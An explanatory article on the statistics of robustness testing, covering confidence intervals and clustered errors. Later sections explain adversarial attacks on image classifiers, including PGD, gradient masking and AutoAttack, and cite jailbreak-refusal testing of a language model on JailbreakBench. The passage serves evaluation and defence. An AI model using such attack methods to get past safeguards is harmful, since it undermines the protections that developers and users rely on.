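# How sure can we be of a machine-learning model's measured robustness, and why must it be monitored after deployment?

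## What does a robustness measurement measure, and what can be uncertain about it?

Robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to maintain its performance when its inputs or the conditions of its use change, whether by accident or through an attack. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from example data instead of hand-written rules. Developers usually test it on more examples of the same kind, so it can do well in testing and still fail when conditions change. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model for grading photographs of the retina that had matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Developers run robustness tests to reproduce such changes before deployment and measure how much performance drops.

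That number means little until someone states which changes it refers to. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 274 publications and found eight different concepts of robustness, including robustness to noisy inputs, missing data, wrong labels in the training data and deliberate attacks. Freiesleben and Grote propose that every claim of robustness should name four things: what has to stay stable (the target), what changes (the modifier), how far it may change (the domain) and how much movement in the target is acceptable (the tolerance). A full claim would be that this classifier's accuracy falls by no more than 10 percentage points in fog up to a stated density. They also point out that every model's performance drops under some conditions, so a claim without a domain cannot be true.

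### Inside and outside the intended domain

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines robustness in its draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No model could meet that definition literally, but the draft makes it usable by distinguishing two kinds of circumstance. ISO illustrates the distinction with a speech-recognition system built for German as people speak it in Germany.

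In-domain robustness concerns difficult conditions within the intended use. For the German system, these include distant voices in the background, a cheap microphone, a damaged audio file, and rare words such as technical terms borrowed from English. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs from outside the intended use, such as Austrian German, which differs in vocabulary and pronunciation. Users can learn from a test on Austrian speakers what to expect if they try the system on such speech, but the test does not imply that the system was designed for it.

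A change in proportions also counts as out-of-distribution, even if every input is of a familiar type. ISO's example is a system intended for equal numbers of men and women that ends up with 80% male speakers. If it transcribed 95% of men's sentences correctly and 85% of women's, its overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 93% without any change in the model. If 80% of the speakers were women instead, it would fall to 87%.

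ISO places deliberate attacks under in-domain robustness, whereas Freiesleben and Grote treat an attack as a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) does the same. A statement that a model is "robust in-domain" may therefore include or exclude attacks, depending on whose definition the writer follows.

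### Four attributes and their metrics

Testers measure robustness one attribute at a time. The simplest attribute is stability under small random disturbances, and its usual metric is the failure rate, the share of test cases in which the disturbance changes the output. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) expresses stability as the probability that $f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)$, where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an input and $\varepsilon$ a random perturbation. For text, a tester can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and count how often the answer changes. Because the method doesn't compare outputs with correct answers, testers don't need to label the data, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score.

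Measuring accuracy under common corruptions does require knowing the correct answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the test set ImageNet-C by taking the photographs from a standard image-recognition test and applying 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, blur and compression, each at five strengths. The usual metric is accuracy on the clean images minus accuracy on the corrupted ones, in percentage points.

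Even a metric this simple involves choices that can reverse a conclusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, an early neural network for images, with the later ResNet-50. ResNet-50's error rates on corrupted images averaged 77% of AlexNet's, so it was more robust by that measure. But its error rate on clean images had fallen proportionally more, from 43.5% to 23.9%. When they counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, robustness had hardly changed and had if anything declined.

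Measured robustness also depends on how results for different kinds of damage are combined. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested current vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 settings of image damage. For one model, Molmo2-8B, the average drop on the more visual of the two question sets works out at about 2 points, but the worst setting, a severe resampling of the image, lowered the score by 33.9. How bad the damage looks is a poor guide to the loss. Across nine models, a mild "frosted glass" blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, and a severe darkening by only 1.6. An average also depends on how much weight each kind of damage gets. ImageNet-C weights all 15 of its kinds equally, although no actual camera's images are affected equally often by fog, frost and compression. Freiesleben and Grote's definition avoids the weighting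 because it requires the target to stay within tolerance for every change in the domain, so a model fails if one setting takes it outside tolerance.

For unfamiliar data, the metric is again a drop in performance, but between two separate collections, such as German and Austrian recordings. The tester has to make sure that the collections differ mainly in the property being tested. If the Austrian sentences are also longer, the drop reflects sentence length as well as dialect. Ben Braiek and Khomh also describe effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on the shifted data with the accuracy expected from its results on ordinary data, based on a large set of other models.

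Resistance to deliberate attack is a worst-case attribute. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model err. One metric is the share of inputs for which an attacker can cause an error without exceeding a set size of alteration. Another is the smallest harmful perturbation, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's decision. A larger value means a more robust model. Both metrics require searching for the worst case, whereas the noise and corruption tests only draw examples. With language models, testers more often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts (or of attack goals) that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

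### Five hundred photographs in fog

Suppose an image classifier labels 450 of 500 photographs correctly, or 90%. The tester adds artificial fog to the same photographs, and the classifier now labels 410 correctly, or 82%, a net drop of 8 points. The fog could have spoiled 48 correct answers and turned 8 wrong ones right by luck. In that case, at least 56 answers changed, so the same test would also give a stability failure rate of at least 11%.

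The quantity of interest, called the estimand, might be the drop in accuracy over all the foggy photographs the classifier will be given after deployment. The 8-point drop measured on the 500 photographs is an estimate of it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction. According to the news outlet ExecutiveGov, it uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, 82% is its exact accuracy on these 500 foggy pictures but an uncertain estimate of its accuracy on others.

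Part of the uncertainty is sampling error. A different 500 photographs might have shown a drop of 6 points or of 10, because they would include different easy and hard cases. This error shrinks as the number of photographs grows. A confidence interval expresses its size. For this drop, a standard 95% interval runs from about 5 to 11 points. The 95% means that if many testers each drew their own 500 photographs and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true drop.

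Systematic error, or bias, does not shrink as the test set grows. Hendrycks and Dietterich simulated fog by laying algorithmically generated, random cloud-like patterns over photographs, so their fog does not thicken with distance as real fog does. If real fog lowers the classifier's accuracy by 12 points and the artificial kind lowers it by 8, a test on 50,000 photographs will produce a very narrow interval around 8, well below the true value of 12. The interval covers only sampling error, so it does not reveal the bias.

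Using the same corrupted images in every run makes a result repeatable, but it does not remove sampling error. Saxena and colleagues gave each image a single fixed version of every random corruption, and concluded that the irregular patterns they saw "reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance". But their two question sets had 869 and 532 items, and a different selection of questions could have given different patterns. They are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they allow that noise may explain why some corruptions appeared to improve accuracy by less than half a point. For a single model, half a point on 869 questions is about four answers.

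The width of the interval matters most when a measurement decides a yes-or-no question. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe the procedure of the French research programme Confiance.ai. Engineers perturb the test data, compare the model's behaviour with its normal behaviour, and count the requirement as met if the difference is no larger than a maximum set in advance. With a maximum of 10 points, the fog classifier passes with its measured drop of 8, but its interval extends to 11, so the true drop may well be over the limit.

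### Other ways to be wrong

Having too few test cases is the most familiar source of uncertainty and the easiest to quantify. Most other sources are systematic or involve something the test never sampled.

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The attacker's search may miss the worst perturbation, so it can overestimate the size of the smallest harmful one and undercount vulnerable inputs, but it can't err in the other direction. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new attacks often defeated new defences quickly, which means that many early robustness figures depended as much on the attack used as on the model.

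A judge's errors can make the measured attack success rate too high or too low. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) derives how far the expected measured rate is from the true rate when the judge misses some successes and counts some failures as successes. If the judge errs more often on one system's responses than on another's, the comparison between the two systems is also biased.

Rare failures escape small tests altogether. A fault that affects one photograph in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 500.

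A robustness score can also depend on chance in training. Training starts from random numbers, so a developer who repeats it with different ones gets a different model. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a check in which developers retrain a model several times, changing little more than the random seed, and compare how the resulting models behave in stress tests. If the results differ greatly, a robustness score describes only the particular model tested and is weak evidence about the training method. This variation matters to someone who retrains the model every month, but someone who deploys exactly the tested model can ignore it.

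The quantity being estimated can also change after deployment. The classifier may be used with a new camera or in a foggier region, its developers may update it, and attackers may learn from their failures. Even if the original measurement was accurate, it may describe conditions that no longer hold.

### A model's uncertainty and the tester's

In machine learning, "uncertainty" can also mean the uncertainty of a single prediction, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty about measured robustness. A classifier normally gives a probability to each category, and engineers use those probabilities to judge how uncertain its prediction for one picture is. Shannon entropy summarises them as $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of category $k$. It is zero when one category has all the probability, and for ten categories it reaches its maximum of 3.3 bits when all are equally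 likely. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same picture through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and measures how much the predictions vary.

ISO's draft standard lists both entropy and variance among its methods for assessing robustness. ISO reasons that low entropy across all predictions suggests a more robust network, and that low variance for most inputs marks a robust one. Neither calculation uses the right answer, so both values can be low when the model is wrong. Suppose fog leads an image classifier to label nearly every photograph "road" with a probability of 99%. Its entropy is then about 0.1 bits, and repeated runs with dropout may well agree, even though its accuracy has collapsed. Attackers can also make a model confidently wrong. Freiesleben and Grote cite a case in which imperceptible noise made a model classify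 moles as malignant tumours with high confidence.

Measurements also show that a model's confidence and accuracy don't always change together. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 19 kinds of image corruption. They found that mild corruption can raise accuracy, through unstable changes from wrong to right answers, while making the probabilities over the answer options worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich left predicted probabilities out of their stability metric because networks differ in calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Entropy could still serve as a rough substitute for accuracy in fog if someone has shown that confidence and correctness fall together there, but showing this requires labelled foggy photographs, which the tester can use to count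 the errors directly.

The sampling error in a robustness score can't be worked out from the model's predictive uncertainty alone, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Ben Braiek and Khomh divide predictive uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from randomness in the data, and an epistemic part, which comes from the limits of the model and its training data. More training data can reduce the epistemic part, but sampling error depends on the amount of test data. If the test grows from 500 photographs to 50,000, the confidence interval around the measured drop becomes about ten times narrower, while the entropy of any given prediction stays the same.

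Freiesleben and Grote recommend predictive uncertainty for deciding when to trust a single output. They prefer robustness for evaluating a model as a whole, partly because an uncertainty estimate weights each scenario by how likely it is, so it can stay low even when a rare scenario would be disastrous. The same clause of ISO's draft also includes a different kind of method, which estimates the probability that a network violates a stated robustness property. That probability is a proper estimand, and a tester can put a confidence interval around its estimate.

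## How wide is the error bar on a robustness score?

Most robustness scores are proportions, such as the share of photographs a classifier gets wrong in fog. If a tester draws $n$ cases independently and the model fails on a share $\hat p$ of them, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

The standard error is roughly how far a measured share typically lies from the true failure rate. When a large test is repeated many times, the measured shares follow a bell curve around the true rate, and 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The simplest confidence interval, the Wald interval, is therefore $\hat p \pm 1.96\,SE$. For 9 failures in 100 tests, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points and the interval runs from 3.4% to 14.6%.

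### Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson

The Wald interval uses a standard error calculated from the measured share, although the spread of possible results depends on the true rate. If the true rate were 16%, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and a result of 9% would be 1.9 standard errors away. The test therefore doesn't rule out 16%, even though the Wald interval ends below 15%.

The Wilson interval corrects this. It contains every candidate rate $p$ for which the measured share lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at $p$ itself. Solving for $p$ gives

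$$\frac{\hat p + z^2/2n}{1+z^2/n} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+z^2/n}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 9 failures in 100 tests, this interval runs from about 4.8% to 16.2%. It extends further above 9% than below it.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which 9 or fewer failures in 100 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which 9 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. Whatever the true rate is, the interval covers it at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

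The choice of interval method matters most when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 2%, about 13% of 100-case tests contain no failures, and the Wald interval then shrinks to a single point at 0%.

| Interval | Result for 9 failures in 100 | How often it covers a true rate of 2% (100 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 3.4% to 14.6% | 87% |
| Wilson | 4.8% to 16.2% | 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 4.2% to 16.4% | 98% |

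The Wald interval can also include impossible failure rates. For one failure in 20 tests, it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%.

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many test cases. At a failure rate near 9%, a margin of 3 percentage points requires about 350 cases, and a margin of 1 point requires about 3,100. Rates near 50% require more cases for the same margin. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports margins of 12 to 14 points for attack success rates near 50% on single tasks, and 5.5 to 6.9 points for 200 pooled cases. With margins like these, a defence that lowers the attack success rate from 50% to 45% is hard to tell from one that does nothing.

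For scores that are averages of other quantities, the standard error is $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual values. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) uses this formula for the average distance between a programming task and the first rewording on which a model fails. The paper concludes that its estimates have "very high precision", which means that a different set of similar tasks would give a similar average. The search could still have missed closer rewordings on which the model fails.

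### How small is too small?

The normal approximation behind the Wald interval is the subject of a debate among people who evaluate language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to report standard errors with every score, and recommended the normal approximation for tests with many questions. Miller also gave a formula for the number of questions that a comparison between two models needs. In its simplest form it is

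$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2/\delta^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference one wants to detect and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a question. The two $z$ values depend on the accepted rates of false alarms and missed differences. With $\omega^2 = 1/9$, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 969 questions.

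Many tests are much smaller. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that specialised tests often have tens or hundreds of items, because experts have to write and check them. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval performed well even in small tests.

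For a test of 1,000 questions the disagreement has little practical effect, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the approximation for tests of more than about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues' figure, that the interval misses the truth 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The approximation does worse near the ends of that range, as the 87% coverage for a true rate of 2% shows, and developers of robust models hope to report failure rates near zero. Bowyer and colleagues also deny that any fixed sample size makes the approximation safe. There is little reason to risk using it for a single proportion, since standard software calculates a Wilson interval in one line.

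A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which failure rates are plausible before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+k,\,1+n-k)$, and its middle 95% is called a credible interval. For 9 failures in 100 tests, it is almost identical to the Wilson interval but means something different. If one accepts the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the credible interval. The Wilson interval is a confidence interval, which means that the method would capture the true rate in about 95% of many repeated tests.

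Bowyer and colleagues addressed the usual objection, that the prior is arbitrary, by simulating models that were much better or worse than a uniform prior would suggest. The Bayesian intervals generally still covered the true value at least as often as those based on the normal approximation. In a very small test, though, the prior does affect the estimate. After one failure in 20 tests, the updated distribution has a mean of 9%, compared with an observed failure rate of 5%, and this will look pessimistic to a developer with good reason to expect a rate below 1%.

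### A drop measured on the same inputs

A robustness test usually compares two scores for the same inputs, before and after perturbation. Suppose a classifier labels 460 of 500 clean photographs correctly (92%) and 400 of the perturbed versions (80%). The drop is 12 points. If the clean and perturbed photographs were separate random samples, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08}{500}+\frac{0.80\times0.20}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

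But they are the same photographs, so the tester can look at what happened to each one. The perturbation spoiled 70 correct answers and turned 10 wrong answers right. With $b$ answers lost and $c$ gained, the drop is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval narrows from 7.8–16.2 points to 8.7–15.3 points. To get the same precision from separate samples, the tester would need about 800 photographs in each condition.

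Pairing helps because a photograph that is hard when clean tends to be hard when perturbed, so the subtraction cancels much of the variation in difficulty. But pairing doesn't always reduce the standard error. If the perturbation had spoiled 100 answers and corrected 40, the drop would still be 12 points, but the paired standard error would be 2.3 points, larger than the unpaired one. The paired value would still be the correct one, because the unpaired formula wrongly treats the clean and perturbed results as independent. Readers can't calculate the paired error from 92% and 80% alone, so testers should also publish how many answers the perturbation spoiled and how many it corrected.

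Pairing also makes comparisons between models more precise. In Wang's example, two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired analysis, but by only about 8 in a paired one. To compare the robustness of two models, a tester can calculate each model's drop on every input, subtract one from the other, and use the standard error of those differences.

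### The bootstrap

Some scores, such as the ratio of one model's error rate on corrupted images to another's, have no convenient formula for the standard error. The bootstrap estimates their uncertainty by resampling the test. A computer draws 500 photographs at random from the 500 tested, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated scores is the interval. Every draw must keep a photograph's clean and perturbed results together, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

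Bootstrapping does not make error bars reliable on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for each simulated test, and the intervals still covered the truth too rarely, much like the normal ones. A resample contains only cases from the original test, so a model that passed every case also passes every resample. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions, where the formula gives practically the same answer.

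### Many copies of one input

A tester who applies 15 kinds of corruption to 500 photographs gets 7,500 results, but they are not 7,500 independent pieces of evidence. If one photograph shows an unusual object, the classifier may fail on most of its 15 copies. Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

$$\text{deff} = 1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of copies per input and $\rho$ measures how similar the results for one input are. It is 0 if copies of the same photograph are no more alike than copies of different ones, and 1 if the model always does equally well on every copy. With $\rho = 0.5$ the design effect is 8, so the 7,500 results are worth about 940 independent ones. At a failure rate of 20%, the standard error is 1.3 points instead of the 0.5 that the simple formula gives. Making more copies hardly helps. However many the tester makes,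 500 photographs are never worth more than $500/\rho$, or 1,000, independent cases.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew one problem from each of 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

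Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data. The tester subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the differences within each cluster. If $D_c$ is the sum for cluster $c$ and $n$ is the total number of scores, the formula amounts to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

This error is large when results within a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, because the differences then add up instead of cancelling. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. When every photograph has the same number of copies, the tester can get nearly the same result by averaging the 15 drops for each photograph and treating the 500 averages as the data.

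These corrections need a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's experiment, a bootstrap that resampled whole templates covered the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. For sets of 40 programming tasks from a single software project, a bootstrap over projects never covered the true score, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ from earlier results and uses that estimate to widen the ordinary interval. This restored coverage to 93–98% for average scores on tests concentrated in few sources.

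### Models that answer differently each time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer in one run and a harmful one in the next. If a tester runs each of $n$ prompts $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the model's long-run average score on a prompt, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its score from run to run on that prompt. More runs reduce only the second term. In an example of Miller's, the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Two runs per prompt then reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Treating 100 prompts with 50 runs each as 5,000 independent cases would therefore make the interval far too narrow.

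Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behaviour under test. Averaging several runs is a safer way to reduce this randomness and is often worthwhile. In Wang's measurements of correctness tests, the randomness of answers usually added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

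Repeated runs can also reveal failures that an average hides. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the 100 harmful prompts in the JailbreakBench test set. The model refused most of the prompts almost every time, but the researchers calculated a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. If a model fails to refuse a prompt in a single run, that run can't show whether it fails on that prompt rarely or almost always.

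Running every prompt many times takes a lot of compute. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reduces the number of runs needed by estimating how success rates are distributed across all tasks, so that results on some tasks inform the estimates for others. With 5 runs per task, its estimates stayed close to reference values from 80 runs. The method can also estimate how much a model's performance depends on the wording of its instructions, by comparing prompt templates instead of tasks.

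For a claim about a training method, the tester has to repeat the training as well. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Lehmann and Paromau (2026) trained an image classifier many times in two series. They varied the random choices in the search for training settings in the first series and in the alteration of training images in the second. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 87.4% and 87.2%. The 10th percentile, the accuracy that a tenth of runs fell below, differed more, with an interval of 87.0% to 87.3% in the first series and 86.0% to 86.8% in the second. Lehmann and Paromau found that 10 to 25 training runs are enough for useful intervals of this kind, although extreme percentiles need more.

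### The worst of many corruptions

Testers often single out the corruption type that caused the largest drop. This figure tends to be too high, because sampling error raises some estimates and lowers others, and the largest is likely to be one that it raised. Suppose that 15 corruption types all truly cause a drop of 10 points, and that each estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the errors were independent, the largest measured drop would average about 13 points. When every corruption is tested on the same photographs, the errors are partly shared, so the overestimate is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it would average about 2 points instead of 3.

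A tester can avoid this bias by using half the photographs to find the worst type and the other half to measure its effect. The tester can also use all the data and widen the intervals instead. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the 15 types, so each interval extends 2.94 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. The probability that all 15 intervals contain their true values is then at least about 95%.

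The worst drop that Saxena and colleagues measured for Molmo2-8B was more than 30 points above the model's average drop, which is too large a gap to explain by selecting the worst of many results alone. If all 133 true drops were equal and each measurement had a standard error of about 2 points, chance would typically put the largest measured drop only about 5 points above the average.

The problem also arises with the worst of many prompts, and Bayesian estimates don't automatically solve it. If a model refused each of 100 harmful prompts in all 50 runs, separate uniform priors would still give an estimate of about 91% for the lowest refusal rate, because the small remaining doubts about each prompt add up. This effect can't account for the prompt in Kher and colleagues' test with a refusal rate below 2%.

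### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Which of these errors belong in the interval depends on the quantity being estimated. NIST AI 800-3, a report by Keller and colleagues that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed set of questions, so only variation between runs causes sampling error. Generalized accuracy covers all similar questions, so the choice of questions also causes sampling error. The simple formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, as NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains.

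Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model describes the probability $p_{ij}$ that language model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j-d_i, \qquad d_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

where $a_j$ is the ability of the language model and $d_i$ the difficulty of the question. The formula treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, so the evaluator can calculate the expected accuracy on new questions from the same curve.

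They applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averaging, but its intervals were narrower. Two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one is better on these particular questions, but there is no clear evidence that it would be better on others.

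The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, their performance on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. More runs per question would therefore help most with the logic task, and more questions with the table task.

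A robustness test can use the same approach by adding a term for the perturbation. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a similar method to compare answers to the same prompts under different conditions, such as with and without web search. Its statistical model gives each prompt its own baseline, which preserves the pairing and accounts for repeated runs. The talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* recommends this broader family of models and calls Miller's approach "very myopic", though not wrong.

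The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, including one about the shape of the difficulty distribution. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these against the data. It is harder to check whether the questions represent the wider population, because test designers rarely draw them at random from all possible questions. Miller calls this population hypothetical. An interval for generalized accuracy in fog therefore applies to photographs like the 500 in the test, and someone still has to judge whether the deployed camera will produce such photographs.

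## If an attack fails, is the model robust or was the attack weak?

To measure resistance to attack, a tester has to find the most harmful alteration of each input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation:

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

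Here $y_i$ is the correct label of input $x_i$, $\Delta$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. For small colour pictures, researchers usually let the attacker change each of a pixel's colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Calculating $R$ exactly takes far too long for a large network, so testers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful perturbation. Finding one proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that input, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

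The error from missed perturbations is systematic, so testing more inputs doesn't reduce it. Suppose a classifier is still right on 600 of 1,000 pictures after an attack, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 63%. If a stronger attack would break another 200, robust accuracy on those pictures is only 40%, well below the interval. The upper end of the interval is still useful, because missed perturbations can only lower the true value, but the lower end is of little use without evidence that the attack missed very few.

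### How a search can miss

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original picture or at a random point nearby and tries to increase the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier is doing. At each step the program calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, and moves the picture in the direction that increases the loss. If the result exceeds the size limit, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted picture. In symbols,

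$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the move back inside the limit.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss. That loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. When $p$ is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by accident, because multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a large constant pushes $p$ towards 1 without changing any of its decisions. When Croce and Hein divided one defended model's scores by a constant, the same attack found many more pictures that fooled it. Another model kept 89% accuracy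 under a gradient attack with the usual loss, but less than 1% under one whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores.

An attack can fail because of gradient masking, in which the defence makes gradients useless for finding harmful inputs but does not remove those inputs. Rounding pixel values or adding random noise inside the model can have this effect.

### Broken defences and a public leaderboard

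By 2019, researchers had proposed many defences for image classifiers, and other researchers had broken most of them soon after publication. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) blamed much of this on poor testing. They asked developers to state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Developers should then try as hard as they can to break their own defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because their designers tuned them against older defences.

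Carlini and colleagues also published a checklist for avoiding common mistakes, but warned against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not meet all of them.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, so that anyone could run it without tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and one, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. They ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers, not counting defences that use randomness. For 48 of them, measured accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8.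 One classifier of handwritten digits fell from 64% to 0%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

Croce and colleagues then built RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack and also records a model's accuracy under any other attack that lowers it further. They excluded models that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because standard attacks are unreliable on them.

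In April 2026, the main RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, contained 98 defended models. The top-ranked model labelled 93.7% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.7% under attack. A well-known defence from 2018 reached 44.0% under attack, and an ordinary undefended model scored 0%. No entry was newer than 2024.

The second-ranked model would be first if models were ranked by AutoAttack alone. It scores 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.1%. The defence adds an operation that interferes with gradients, and the stronger attack uses an approximation of that operation to calculate the gradients. Two papers from mid-2026 therefore name different leaders for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy and puts the 75.3% model first, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) follows the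 leaderboard's order. On RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the same defence falls from 44.8% to 42.3% and also drops from first place to second.

### From 62% to 11%

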